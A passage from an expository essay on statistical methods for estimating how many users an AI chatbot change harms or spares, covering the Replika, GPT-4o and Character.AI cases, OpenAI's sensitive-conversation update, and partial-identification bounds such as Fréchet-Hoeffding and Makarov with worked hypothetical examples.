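When a company changes a product for a whole group of users at once, researchers can compare that group's outcomes before and after. To remove the effects of season and news, they subtract the change over the same period in a group that kept the old version. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the change.

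In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after an order from Italy's data protection authority, and many users felt that their companion had rejected them. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts in Reddit groups about the app. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 of the 3,072 before the change to 63 of the 9,721 after it. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022, a difference of 12 points.

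The timing makes it hard to doubt that the change upset people, but these are rates among posts, not people. The daily number of posts quadrupled, one unhappy user can write several, and people who were already struggling may not have mentioned it until the change gave them something to complain about. Users who were unaffected or relieved had less reason to write. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their work can't establish causation. Most of their data end in February, a few weeks before Replika restored the feature for its earlier users. A fall in distress after the feature returned would have strengthened the case that removing it caused harm.

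The same change seems to have prevented another kind of harm. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined reviews of Replika in Google's app store, where complaints that the chatbot had sexually harassed users had peaked at about 3% of reviews. These complaints fell significantly after Replika restricted its sexual features. A company would have judged the change harmful from Reddit alone and helpful from the reviews alone. Neither source gives the number of people affected.

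OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to, with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back and retired it in early 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 50,000 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 15% of them described personal experiences with the model. The campaign attracted people who felt a loss, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) shows how unrepresentative such posts can be. Emotional engagement with the chatbot came up in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release, but it accounts for only about 1.8% of ChatGPT use. The paper takes this gap as evidence of how strongly the change affected these users. That may be right, but to get a harm rate we would need to know how many of them were harmed and how many would have been harmed without the change.

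Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, offers a more promising comparison. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations on 25 November 2025. Researchers could compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept their access, before and after that date. The "before" period would have to start before the company imposed a two-hour daily limit, which came ahead of the ban, according to the television station WDEF in *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Teenagers who gave a false age or moved to another app would make the ban's effect look smaller than it was.

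Such a study would also need data on everyone's health, whether or not they complained about the app. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* uses this kind of data, from a national survey of about 11,500 teenagers a year, to compare American states that banned phones in schools with states that didn't. Its results are preliminary because bans in 21 states took effect only in autumn 2025 and little later data exists.

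When a change was neither assigned by lottery nor introduced suddenly, researchers can match people who experienced it with similar people who didn't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users on how often they posted and how often they had already expressed depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. This matching can't account for events that users didn't post about. For example, if people tend to take up an AI companion just after a break-up they never mentioned, the effects of the break-up will look like effects of the companion.

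### From fewer bad responses to fewer injuries

Companies usually measure outputs rather than injuries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results of an update, which went live on 3 October according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI estimated how many weekly users showed signs of three kinds of problem and how much less often the updated model gave responses that fell short of the company's guidelines. It also asked clinicians to compare the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

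| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in substandard responses in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 42% |

These are large improvements in the model's output, but the figures are less exact than they look. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it detects them can change the figures significantly. Clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a separate clinical assessment of several OpenAI models, reached a different conclusion, giving GPT-4o the highest scores for the safety of its advice.

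OpenAI published no figures on injuries, so we have to guess how many the update prevented. Out of a million weekly users, about 1,500 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose 150 of them used to get a substandard response. With a 65% reduction, about 98 fewer people would get one each week. If one in 100 of those responses would have led to an injury that a better one would have prevented, the update prevents about one injury a week. If the figure is one in 10,000, it prevents about one every two years. If the new style of response causes harm to even one of the 1,500 users each week, that could cancel the whole benefit.

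A measure like this misled doctors in the 1980s. They gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

A fall in bad responses would be better evidence of fewer injuries if several trials had measured both and found that they fell together. When OpenAI published its figures, the technology newsletter Platformer hoped only that within a year the company would release data on whether its changes had made the harms themselves less common.

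Even a fall in hospital stays after 3 October wouldn't have shown that the update worked, because OpenAI was making several other changes at about the same time. At the start of September it had promised parental controls within a month. In late September it was testing a system that moved sensitive conversations to other models, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. A company could separate the effects of two of these changes by randomising each one independently before everyone has both, so that some users get both, some get one and some get neither.

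### Missing people and unreported harms

Participants who drop out of a trial can undo its randomisation, and when harms are rare, even a few missing people can change the result. Suppose our provider loses touch with 500 users in each half and finds 135 harms among the remaining 4,500 users without the change and 90 among the 4,500 with it. The rates are still 3% and 2%. But some users with the change may have disappeared because the early referral made them feel rejected. If 60 of the 500 missing from that half came to harm, the true rate with the change is 150 in 5,000, or 3%. The change then has no benefit if the missing users in the other half fared no worse than the rest of that half.

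In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed the four weeks. Longer studies often lose many more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them (37%) about a year later. It applied a statistical correction for the missing people, but any such correction relies on assumptions about why they didn't answer. Hong and colleagues reasonably counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, because someone who leaves the laboratory doesn't complete the experiment. A provider, however, can't assume that a user who stops using the chatbot stays well.

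Participants also sometimes use what the trial is meant to withhold from them. Four of the 76 participants in the internet-only arm told Hong and colleagues that they had occasionally used AI tools for help. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* blocked a list of AI services in participants' browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for new conversations. The account check could reveal ChatGPT use on a phone, but not use of another company's phone app. Under the specification for the early referral, turning to other products counts as part of the outcome, so the comparison of the two arms is still valid. But the comparison measures the effect of this provider's change when people can use other products, which may be much smaller than the effect of the referral itself.

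Unreported harms also distort the comparison. If the provider misses half of the harms in both arms, it sees rates of 1.5% without the change and 1% with it, instead of 3% and 2%. The estimated benefit halves, and the trial needs about 7,700 people per arm instead of 3,800. If the provider misses a larger share of harms in one arm, it can reach the wrong conclusion. For example, users whom the chatbot refers to a crisis line may be more likely to have a later harm recorded by a hospital. If the provider finds 70% of the harms with the change but only 45% of those without it, it will see rates of 1.4% and 1.35% and conclude that the referral does nothing.

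News reports are even less suitable for estimating harm rates, partly because less severe harms rarely make the news. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* analysed 71 articles about 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots and found that the coverage concentrated on suicides and hospital stays, and often blamed the AI despite limited evidence.

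## Bounding how many people were harmed and how many were spared

Suppose the provider has dealt with dropouts and unreported harms, and estimates from its trial that 3% of users come to harm without the early referral and 2% with it. It still can't tell whether Table A or Table B is right, but it can rule out many other tables. With the early referral, 200 of the 10,000 users come to harm, so the referral harms at most 200. Since 300 would come to harm without it, it must protect at least 100. These limits hold however individual users respond.

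### Bounds from the four-cell table

Let e be the share of users in the "harmed either way" class. The two harm rates then determine the other three cells.

| | Unharmed with the change | Harmed with the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unharmed without the change** | 1 − p0 − p1 + e | p1 − e (harm caused) | 1 − p0 |
| **Harmed without the change** | p0 − e (harm prevented) | e (harmed either way) | p0 |
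| **Total** | 1 − p1 | p1 | 1 |

No cell can be negative. So e can't be larger than the smaller of p0 and p1, and if p0 and p1 add up to more than 1, e must be at least the excess. Subtracting these two extremes from p1 gives the limits on the share caused:

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share caused ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

The share prevented is the share caused plus p0 − p1. In the example, the change causes between 0 and 200 harms and prevents between 100 and 300. Tables A and B are at opposite ends of these ranges.

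Statisticians call these the *Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds*. Every table between Table A and Table B fits the trial, so the bounds are *sharp*, meaning they give the narrowest range consistent with the data. A quantity is *partially identified* when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range like this.

Kallus shows in *Supplementary Materials for What's the Harm?* that the gap between the bounds equals the smallest of p0, p1, 1 − p0 and 1 − p1.

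| Harm rate without the change | Harm rate with the change | Share caused | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 0 to 2% | 1% to 3% |
| 2% | 3% | 1% to 3% | 0 to 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 50% | 0 to 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 0 to 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 3% |

The gap is widest when both rates are 50%, as in the A/B test where half the users click under each version. It disappears when either rate is 0 or 100%. For rare harms it is small in percentage points. Even so, the two-point gap in the example includes everyone who comes to harm with the change.

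If a change raises the harm rate, as in the second row, the lower bound on the share of cases where it caused harm is above zero, so it must have harmed someone. If it lowers the harm rate, the overall rates alone cannot prove that it harmed anyone.

### Splitting users into subgroups

The provider usually knows more about its users than whether they came to harm. Suppose it asks them before the trial whether they have ever been in hospital for a mental health crisis, and 1,000 of the 10,000 say yes. The early referral raises the harm rate from 12% to 15.5% among these vulnerable users and lowers it from 2% to 0.5% among everyone else.

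| | Users | Harmed without the change | Harmed with the change | Harm caused | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1,000 | 120 | 155 | 35 to 155 | 0 to 120 |
| Others | 9,000 | 180 | 45 | 0 to 45 | 135 to 180 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 300 | 200 | 35 to 200 | 135 to 300 |

The totals are the same as before, but the provider now knows that the change causes at least 35 harms, so Table A is wrong. The 35 extra harms among vulnerable users did not show in the overall figures because there were 135 fewer harms among the other users.

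Kallus proves that this is the best way to use such characteristics. In his paper, an outcome of 1 is good and 0 is bad, so his formulas use the chance of a good outcome. In terms of harm rates, if p0(x) and p1(x) are the rates among people with characteristics x, the sharp bounds on the fraction negatively affected are

lower bound = average of max{0, p1(x) − p0(x)}

upper bound = average of min{p1(x), 1 − p0(x)}

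where both averages are over the whole population. Anyone who wants a narrower range needs more informative characteristics or extra assumptions, such as monotonicity. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, for example, gets strictly tighter upper bounds by adding assumptions that it describes as mild.

Splitting users into groups raises the lower bound on the number of people harmed only if the change increases harm in some groups and reduces it in others. If the provider split its users by phone type and harm fell in every group, that lower bound would stay at zero.

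The upper bound is harder to lower. Within a subgroup, the number of people the change harms can't exceed the number who come to harm with it or the number who would have been fine without it. The first number is smaller whenever p0 and p1 add up to less than 100%. The sum is 27.5% for the vulnerable users and 2.5% for the others, so the upper bound in each subgroup is the number who come to harm with the change. Those numbers are 155 and 45, so the overall upper bound is still 200.

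To lower the upper bound, the provider would need a subgroup in which the two rates add up to more than 100%, alongside others in which they don't. Suppose it could identify 100 users with an 80% risk without the change and a 70% risk with it. Only 20 of them would have been fine without the change, so the change could have harmed at most 20, even though 70 come to harm with it. The upper bound for all users would fall from 200 to 150. But a provider could rarely predict from chat logs and a questionnaire that someone has an 80% chance of a death or a night in hospital within 90 days, so the upper bound barely falls for rare harms.

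People's characteristics narrow the range more when the outcome is common and predictable. In one of Kallus's simulations, the fraction negatively affected could be anywhere from 0 to 50% when the characteristics predict nothing, and the range shrinks towards a single value of 25% as they become more predictive.

Even the improved lower bound doesn't identify which users the change harmed. Of the 155 vulnerable users who come to harm with the change, between 35 and 155 would have been fine without it. Kallus suggests starting any search for the people affected with the subgroups that do worse on average, because the lower bound consists entirely of the extra harm in those subgroups. That search could miss people, because the change may also be harming up to 45 of the other users, even though it lowers their overall harm rate.

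Kallus shows that when harm is yes-or-no, the average effect and the share harmed are enough to calculate how the worst-affected users fare. The worst-affected 5% of the 10,000 users are 500 people, including all 35 to 200 whom the change harms. The change therefore raises the harm rate in this group by 7 to 40 percentage points.

### Why simple estimates exaggerate the lower bound

So far we have assumed that the provider knows the exact harm rate in each subgroup. In practice it has to estimate these rates, and if it simply puts the estimates into the formula, it can find harm that didn't happen.

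Suppose Table A is true, so the change harms nobody, and the harm rate falls from 3% to 2% in every subgroup. The provider divides its 10,000 users into 100 subgroups of 100, each with 50 people in each arm of the trial. With so few people, chance alone will make the change look harmful in some subgroups. The formula counts the apparent harm in those subgroups and counts zero for the rest, so the errors don't cancel out. On average, the provider would conclude that the change had caused at least 74 harms.

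The method that Kallus proposes avoids this by using different people to choose the subgroups and to measure the effect. For the lower bound, it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the participants at random into several parts, such as five.
2. Set one part aside and use the others to predict which kinds of user the change puts at greater risk.
3. In the part set aside, compare the outcomes of these users with and without the change, and multiply the difference by their share of all users.
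4. Repeat this for each part and average the results.

In the example with 100 subgroups, some users would still seem to be at greater risk in step 2 by chance. But in step 3 their harm rate would be about one point lower with the change, as it is for everyone. The estimated lower bound would be slightly below zero on average, and the provider would report zero.

Such a *debiased* estimate is also fairly safe if the predictions are poor. If step 2 picks out some users whom the change helps, they pull the estimate down, so the provider understates the certain harm. Mistakes in the equivalent step for the upper bound push that bound up. The range may therefore be wider than necessary, but in a large randomised trial it should still contain the true value. Without randomisation, the provider has to assume that the recorded characteristics account for every relevant difference between the people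 who received the change and those who didn't.

The correction can matter a great deal. *Path-specific harm decomposition* compares a simple method with a debiased one on simulated trials of 5,000 people, for which the researchers could calculate the true bounds. With 95% confidence margins added, the simple method's ranges for total harm contained the true bounds in 7%, 90% and 25% of trials in three settings that differed in how many characteristics the researchers simulated. The debiased method's ranges contained them in every trial.

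Kallus tried his method on a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public service or counselling from private firms. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling slightly raised employment on average, so a government might reasonably make the switch, especially if it saved money. The overall rates alone gave a lower bound of zero on the share of people harmed by the switch. Adding characteristics recorded before the programmes began raised the lower bound, and its entire confidence interval, above zero. Some people who would have found work with private counselling must therefore have stayed unemployed with public counselling.

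The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Across all the comparisons, the lower bounds were at most about 6% and the upper bounds were roughly 22% to 26%. The experiment can therefore prove that these changes harm some people, but the number harmed could be several times the lower bound. Kallus describes the recorded characteristics as "somewhat uninformative".

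### Harms that come in degrees

A yes-or-no outcome treats a night in hospital and a death as the same harm. Suppose the provider separates them and finds this:

| Worst outcome within 90 days | Users without the change | Users with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | 30 |
| Hospital stay | 280 | 170 |
| Neither | 9,700 | 9,800 |

There are still 300 harms without the change and 200 with it, but ten more people die with the change, so it must leave at least ten people worse off. The lower bound was zero when the provider counted both outcomes as one harm.

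The general rule is to count, at each cut-off on the scale, how many more people reach it with the change than without it. The largest of these counts is the lower bound on the number harmed. If ten more people die but 100 fewer have a hospital stay or worse, the lower bound is ten.

Each level on the scale gives a limit on how many people the change makes worse off. Anyone made worse off must either end up above that level with the change or have been below it without the change, so the limit is the sum of the sizes of these two groups. The upper bound is the lowest of these limits. The level "neither" gives a limit of 200, because 200 people are above it with the change and nobody can be below it. The level "hospital stay" gives a limit of 9,730, because 30 people are above it with the change and 9,700 are below it without the change. The change therefore leaves between 10 and 200 people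 worse off.

These are the *Makarov bounds*, named after G. D. Makarov, who published them in 1982. The textbook chapter *Bounds Estimation* traces the idea to a conjecture by the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. When there are only two possible outcomes, the Makarov bounds reduce to the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. Researchers can calculate the bounds separately for each group of people with the same characteristics and average the results, which narrows the range or leaves it unchanged.

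With more than two outcomes, the number of people better off can no longer be calculated from the number worse off alone. Suppose the change makes exactly ten people worse off, and all ten die. If they would otherwise have been hospitalized, the change makes 100 other people better off. If they would otherwise have been unharmed, it makes 110 others better off.

For a continuous measure, such as a score on a distress questionnaire, the bounds can be almost uselessly wide. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both arms, and the change improves the average by a fifth of a standard deviation. The lower bound on the share of people worse off is zero, but the upper bound is 92%, because nearly everyone might get slightly worse while a few people improve a lot. Kallus gives a version of the bounds that counts only people whose outcome worsens by more than a chosen amount,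 but even when that amount is a whole standard deviation, the upper bound is 55%.

So a warm chatbot could have left most people slightly worse off even though Kirk and colleagues found an average effect of zero on emotional health. A provider will usually learn more from a few cut-offs that matter, such as death or a hospital stay, than from asking how many people's scores worsened at all.

### Harm through direct and indirect pathways

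A change can affect the same person in several ways. An early referral might upset a user or reassure her, and it might also lead her to use the chatbot less, which could be good or bad for her. *Path-specific harm decomposition* separates the effect that passes through an intermediate variable, here the amount of chatbot use, from the rest of the effect. It does this with three outcomes for each person:

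- the outcome without the change
- the outcome with the change, if her chatbot use stayed at the level it would have had without the change
- the outcome with the change, if her chatbot use changed as it naturally would

The change does *direct harm* if the second outcome is worse than the first, and *indirect harm* if the third is worse than the second. It does *total harm* if the third is worse than the first, which is the comparison used so far.

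The paper gives an example of a population with two groups of equal size. Applied to the chatbot, it looks like this:

| | Without the change | With the change, chatbot use held fixed | With the change, chatbot use free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Unharmed | Harmed | Unharmed |
| **Group 2** | Harmed | Unharmed | Harmed |

The referral by itself would harm everyone in Group 1, perhaps because it feels like a rejection, but they then spend less time with the chatbot and more with friends, and they stay well. The referral by itself would help everyone in Group 2, but they then lose the chatbot's company and come to harm anyway. Each pathway harms half the population, but the total harm is zero because everyone ends up as they would have without the change.

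This could help a provider improve the change. If the provider rewrote the referral so that nobody felt rejected, Group 1 would be safe even if its members didn't use the chatbot less. If it also found a way to keep Group 2 using the chatbot after a referral, the change would start to prevent harm.

The trouble is that the outcome in the middle column never happens to anyone. No user gets the referral and also uses the chatbot exactly as much as she would have without it, except by coincidence. To estimate even the average of this outcome, the researchers need strong assumptions:

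- People with the same recorded characteristics must be comparable whichever version they get. A randomised trial ensures this.
- Among people with the same characteristics and the same version, those who use the chatbot a lot must be comparable with those who use it little. A trial doesn't ensure this, because users decide for themselves how much to chat.
- Within each set of characteristics, any level of use that matters for the comparison must occur under both versions.

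The second assumption seems especially doubtful for people in distress. Someone whose condition is getting worse may chat all night or stop altogether, and the provider might blame the amount of use for a decline that had already begun. Even if all the assumptions hold, the researchers don't know how the possible outcomes are paired within each person, so they can only calculate Makarov bounds on the harm through each pathway.

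They applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen low-income families housing vouchers to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. The outcome was an adult's psychological distress score, and the intermediate variable was poverty in the neighbourhoods where the family lived.

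| Kind of harm | Estimated bounds on the share of adults harmed | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Indirect | 4% to 94% | 0 to 97% |
| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

The range for indirect harm is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The claim that vouchers worsened the mental health of at least 31% of adults would be important if it is correct, and it doesn't depend on the assumption about neighbourhoods, which only the direct and indirect figures need. But 31% is surprisingly high. A lower bound comes only from differences between people with the same recorded characteristics, so the information collected at the start would have to predict very well whose distress the vouchers would increase. The simple method gave a lower bound of only 13% on the same data. It would be sensible to look for the same result in another trial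 before relying on it.

### Reporting the bounds and the sampling error

With unlimited data, the provider would get the range of 35 to 200 harms. A real trial has sampling error, which makes both ends of the range uncertain. More participants reduce this error but don't narrow the gap between the true bounds.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimated lower bound and adds 1.96 standard errors to the estimated upper bound. In large samples, the resulting range contains the true share at least 95% of the time.

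In the trial with 5,000 users in each arm, about 500 in each arm are vulnerable. If the estimates matched the true rates, the lower bound on harms caused would be 35 per 10,000 users, with a standard error of 22. Subtracting 1.96 times 22 gives a number below zero, so the provider couldn't rule out that the change harms nobody. The upper bound would be 200 per 10,000, with a standard error of 19, and adding 1.96 times 19 gives 237.

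| Users in each arm | Harms caused per 10,000 users | Harms prevented per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 to 237 | 94 to 347 |
| 50,000 | 22 to 212 | 122 to 315 |
| Unlimited | 35 to 200 | 135 to 300 |

The provider would need about 1,500 vulnerable users in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 12% to 15.5%, according to the sample-size formula. It could recruit extra vulnerable users instead of making the whole trial three times as large, as long as it weighted each subgroup's results by its share of all users. The same weighting is needed whenever the people in a trial differ from those who will get the change. Kallus warns that weighting works only if the recorded characteristics account for the differences.

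The provider should choose the subgroups, like its other definitions, before it sees the results, or use a method like Kallus's that chooses them with separate data.

With 50,000 users in each arm, the provider could report: "For every 10,000 users in distress, early referral leads to about 100 fewer serious harms. We estimate that it causes between 35 and 200 serious harms and prevents between 135 and 300. Allowing for sampling error, these ranges widen to 22 to 212 and 122 to 315."

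It should add that the number of harms caused and the number prevented rise together. If the change causes 35 harms, it prevents 135, and if it causes 200, it prevents 300. A press release that combined the fewest harms caused with the most prevented would describe a result the trial rules out.

Every number of harms caused between the two bounds fits the trial data equally well, so the trial gives no reason to prefer the middle of the range, about 118, to 35 or 200. In an ordinary confidence interval, by contrast, values near the centre fit the data better than values near the ends.

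## Assumptions that narrow the bounds or predict effects for individuals

The trial of the early referral shows only that the referral caused between 0 and 200 harms, or between 35 and 200 when the provider analyzes vulnerable users separately. To narrow either range, the provider has to assume something about how each person's two potential outcomes are related, or collect a different kind of data. Some assumptions reduce the range to a single number, but if the assumption is wrong, the number will be wrong too and will look just as precise.

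### Assuming that the change makes nobody worse off

The most common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the referral makes nobody worse off. The "harm caused" class is then empty, so the average effect gives the number of people helped, as Mueller and Pearl (2022) explain in *Personalized Decision Making*. In the example, the fall from 3% to 2% would mean that the referral spared exactly 100 people, as in Table A.

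Few AI changes make this assumption plausible. Correcting a misprinted crisis line number might, since hardly anyone is better off with a number that doesn't work. But a user can take an early referral as a rejection, and a filter that refuses questions about drug doses may protect someone planning an overdose but endanger someone who fears they have already taken one. The assumption is even less plausible for retraining, because in replays, updates have made many answers worse even when average accuracy rose.

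Data can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. The overall harm rate fell, which is consistent with the assumption. But the rise from 12% to 15.5% among vulnerable users would refute it, if the trial were large enough to rule out chance. Even if harm had fallen in every subgroup, the referral could still have hurt a few people in each one while helping a larger number.

The provider could instead make a separate assumption for each subgroup, that the referral never helps a vulnerable user and never hurts anyone else. Under these assumptions, the referral caused exactly 35 harms and prevented 135. But they also imply that the crisis line helped none of the 1,000 people most likely to need it.

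Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, propose a weaker assumption, *stochastic monotonicity*, for cases where luck plays a part. They give each person a probability of harm with the change and another without it, instead of two fixed outcomes, and assume only that the change doesn't raise anyone's probability. A person whose risk fell can still be harmed with the change when she would have escaped harm without it, so the assumption doesn't imply that the change caused no harm.

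In their medical example, a trial alone shows that a treatment harms between 0 and 21% of patients. Adding data on what patients choose for themselves lowers the upper limit to 16%, and stochastic monotonicity lowers it to 11.5%. The assumption lowers the limit much less when harms are rare. In the referral trial, it would lower the upper limit only from 200 to about 196.

Watson and Beckers also examine the assumption that nobody's outcome is certain. In a test built from census data on education and income, they assumed that everyone had at least a 12% chance of each outcome. This narrowed the bounds on the share of people whom a degree would lift above $50,000 a year, from 16 percentage points wide to 3. But they knew that 12% was correct because they had built the test, and they warn that a wrong figure can produce bounds that miss the truth. For the referral, the data would rule out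 a 12% minimum, because the average risk couldn't be 2% if everyone's risk were at least 12%.

### Varying the correlation between the two outcomes

Instead of committing to one assumption, the provider can calculate the answer under many. The usual way is to vary the correlation, ρ, between harm without the change and harm with it. For yes-or-no outcomes,

share harmed either way = p0 × p1 + ρ × √(p0(1 − p0) × p1(1 − p1))

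With harm rates of 3% and 2%, this is 0.0006 + 0.0239ρ. Subtracting it from each harm rate gives the shares caused and prevented.

| Correlation | Harmed either way | Harm caused | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 (minimum) | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| 0 | 6 | 194 | 294 |
| 0.25 | 66 | 134 | 234 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 75 | 175 |
| 0.81 (maximum) | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The correlation can't reach 1, because that would require exactly the same people to come to harm under both versions, and more people come to harm without the referral than with it. The top row is Table B and the bottom row is Table A.

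No trial that observes one outcome per person can show which row is right, because calculating the correlation requires both outcomes from the same people. The provider can still judge which rows are plausible. Severe illness and isolation probably raise a user's risk under both versions, so the correlation is probably positive. If the two outcomes were unrelated among vulnerable users and also unrelated among everyone else, about 20 people would be harmed under both versions, the referral would cause about 180 harms, and the overall correlation would be 0.06. Other shared risks that the provider hasn't recorded would raise the correlation. It would be lower if the people who depend most on the chatbot's company were safe while they had it but in danger when the chatbot referred them elsewhere. Since the provider can't measure these influences, it should publish the whole table rather than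 only the row it finds most plausible.

Even the row for zero correlation has two possible meanings. In *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024), a player can switch from a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two spins are independent, the switch "kills" the player with probability 5/42 and "saves" him with probability 6/42. But the switch lowers every player's risk, so it would be odd to call it harmful.

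Gelman and Mikhaeil then describe two antidotes to an otherwise fatal snakebite. One fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as before, but now switching antidotes does kill particular people who would have lived. Likewise, the 194 harms at zero correlation could have happened to 194 users with some trait that makes a referral dangerous. Or the risk could have fallen from 3% to 2% for all 10,000 users, with chance deciding each outcome. The second possibility satisfies stochastic monotonicity, which is why that assumption lowers the upper limit so little.

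### Learning from people's own choices

People's choices can be evidence of how they would respond to a treatment, but a trial overrides those choices. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds that combine trial data with data on what happens when people decide for themselves. Mueller and Pearl illustrate them with an invented drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it. Once the drug is on sale, 70% of men choose to take it, and the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't.

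Out of every 1,000 men, 700 would therefore take the drug, and 490 of them would survive. The other 300 would avoid it, and 210 of them would survive. The trial gives the total number of survivors if everyone takes the drug and if nobody does. By subtraction, we can find how many of the 700 would have survived without the drug and how many of the 300 would have survived with it.

| | 700 men who would take it | 300 men who would avoid it | All 1,000 (from the trial) |
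|---|---|---|---|
| **Survive with the drug** | 490 (observed) | 490 − 490 = 0 | 490 |
| **Survive without the drug** | 210 − 210 = 0 | 210 (observed) | 210 |

If all 1,000 men took the drug, 490 would survive, and all 490 are men who choose it. So every man who avoids the drug would die if he took it. By the same reasoning, every man who chooses it would die without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The trial alone shows only that it kills between 0 and 21%.

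The trial results for women are almost identical to those for men, but only 27% of the women who choose the drug survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it. The same subtraction shows that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none. Adding the choice data to the trial results therefore makes it possible to identify a difference between men and women that could not be found from the trial alone.

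Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that these exact answers depend on a very strange population, because the men in the example are remarkably good at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them. They cite a proof that the combined data give an exact share harmed only if, within each group (those who would choose the treatment and those who would refuse it), at least one of the two options would give everyone the same outcome. This condition rarely holds for real patients or chatbot users.

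They also prove that the combined data cannot show that a treatment harms anyone unless the treatment raises the average death rate among people who would choose it or among people who would refuse it. A person's choice therefore works like any other characteristic used to divide people into subgroups.

As a less extreme example, suppose a provider makes early referral a setting, and 4,000 of 10,000 users turn it on. Of these, 40 come to harm, as do 120 of the 6,000 who leave it off. In the trial, 200 per 10,000 came to harm with the referral, so if everyone had it, 160 of the 6,000 would come to harm instead of 120. The referral would therefore cause at least 40 harms. The upper limit is still 200, because people's choices, like most other characteristics, don't predict rare harms well enough to lower it.

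These figures also allow a quick test of monotonicity, the assumption that a change hurts nobody. Mueller and Pearl take the test from earlier work by Pearl. If the assumption holds, the harm rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the two rates in the trial. Here it is 1.6%, lower than the 2% when everyone gets the referral, so the referral would have hurt some of the people who turned it down. A rate between 2% and 3% would not have shown that the referral was harmless.

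All this assumes that a user who turns on the setting responds exactly as she would if the provider had imposed it, which Mueller and Pearl call *consistency*. They acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on such an assumption, since taking part in a study changes people's fears and expectations. The assumption is especially doubtful for an early referral, because someone who asked for referrals is unlikely to feel rejected by one. The two sets of data must also describe the same kind of people over a similar period.

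Data can sometimes show that one of these assumptions is wrong. If 250 people who turned on the setting had come to harm, the subtraction would give minus 50 harms for everyone else, which is impossible. But many violations would produce possible numbers, so this check would miss them. A better design would ask all users which version they prefer and then assign versions at random. The provider could then compare the two versions among users with the same preference, without combining a trial with data from elsewhere.

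### Estimating the split from the trial alone

So far, nothing in the trial itself has favoured Table A over Table B. *Counting Defiers* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) argues that a trial can favour one table over the other if we ask only about the people who took part, not a wider population. "Defiers" are people on whom an intervention has the opposite of its intended effect.

They begin with an invented clinic where a doctor offers three of six smokers a payment to quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the three who got no offer. There are 20 ways to choose three patients from six. For each possible split of the patients into effect classes, we can count how many of the 20 choices would have given this result. The table shows the splits in which four of the six patients would quit if offered the payment and two of the six would quit if not.

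| Would quit only if paid | Would quit only if not paid | Would quit either way | Would never quit | Draws that give the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 20 |

The last split makes the result most likely, so Christy and Kowalski would estimate that the payment stops two patients from quitting. But the evidence is weak, because 9 of the 20 draws could still have given the same result if the payment made no difference to anyone.

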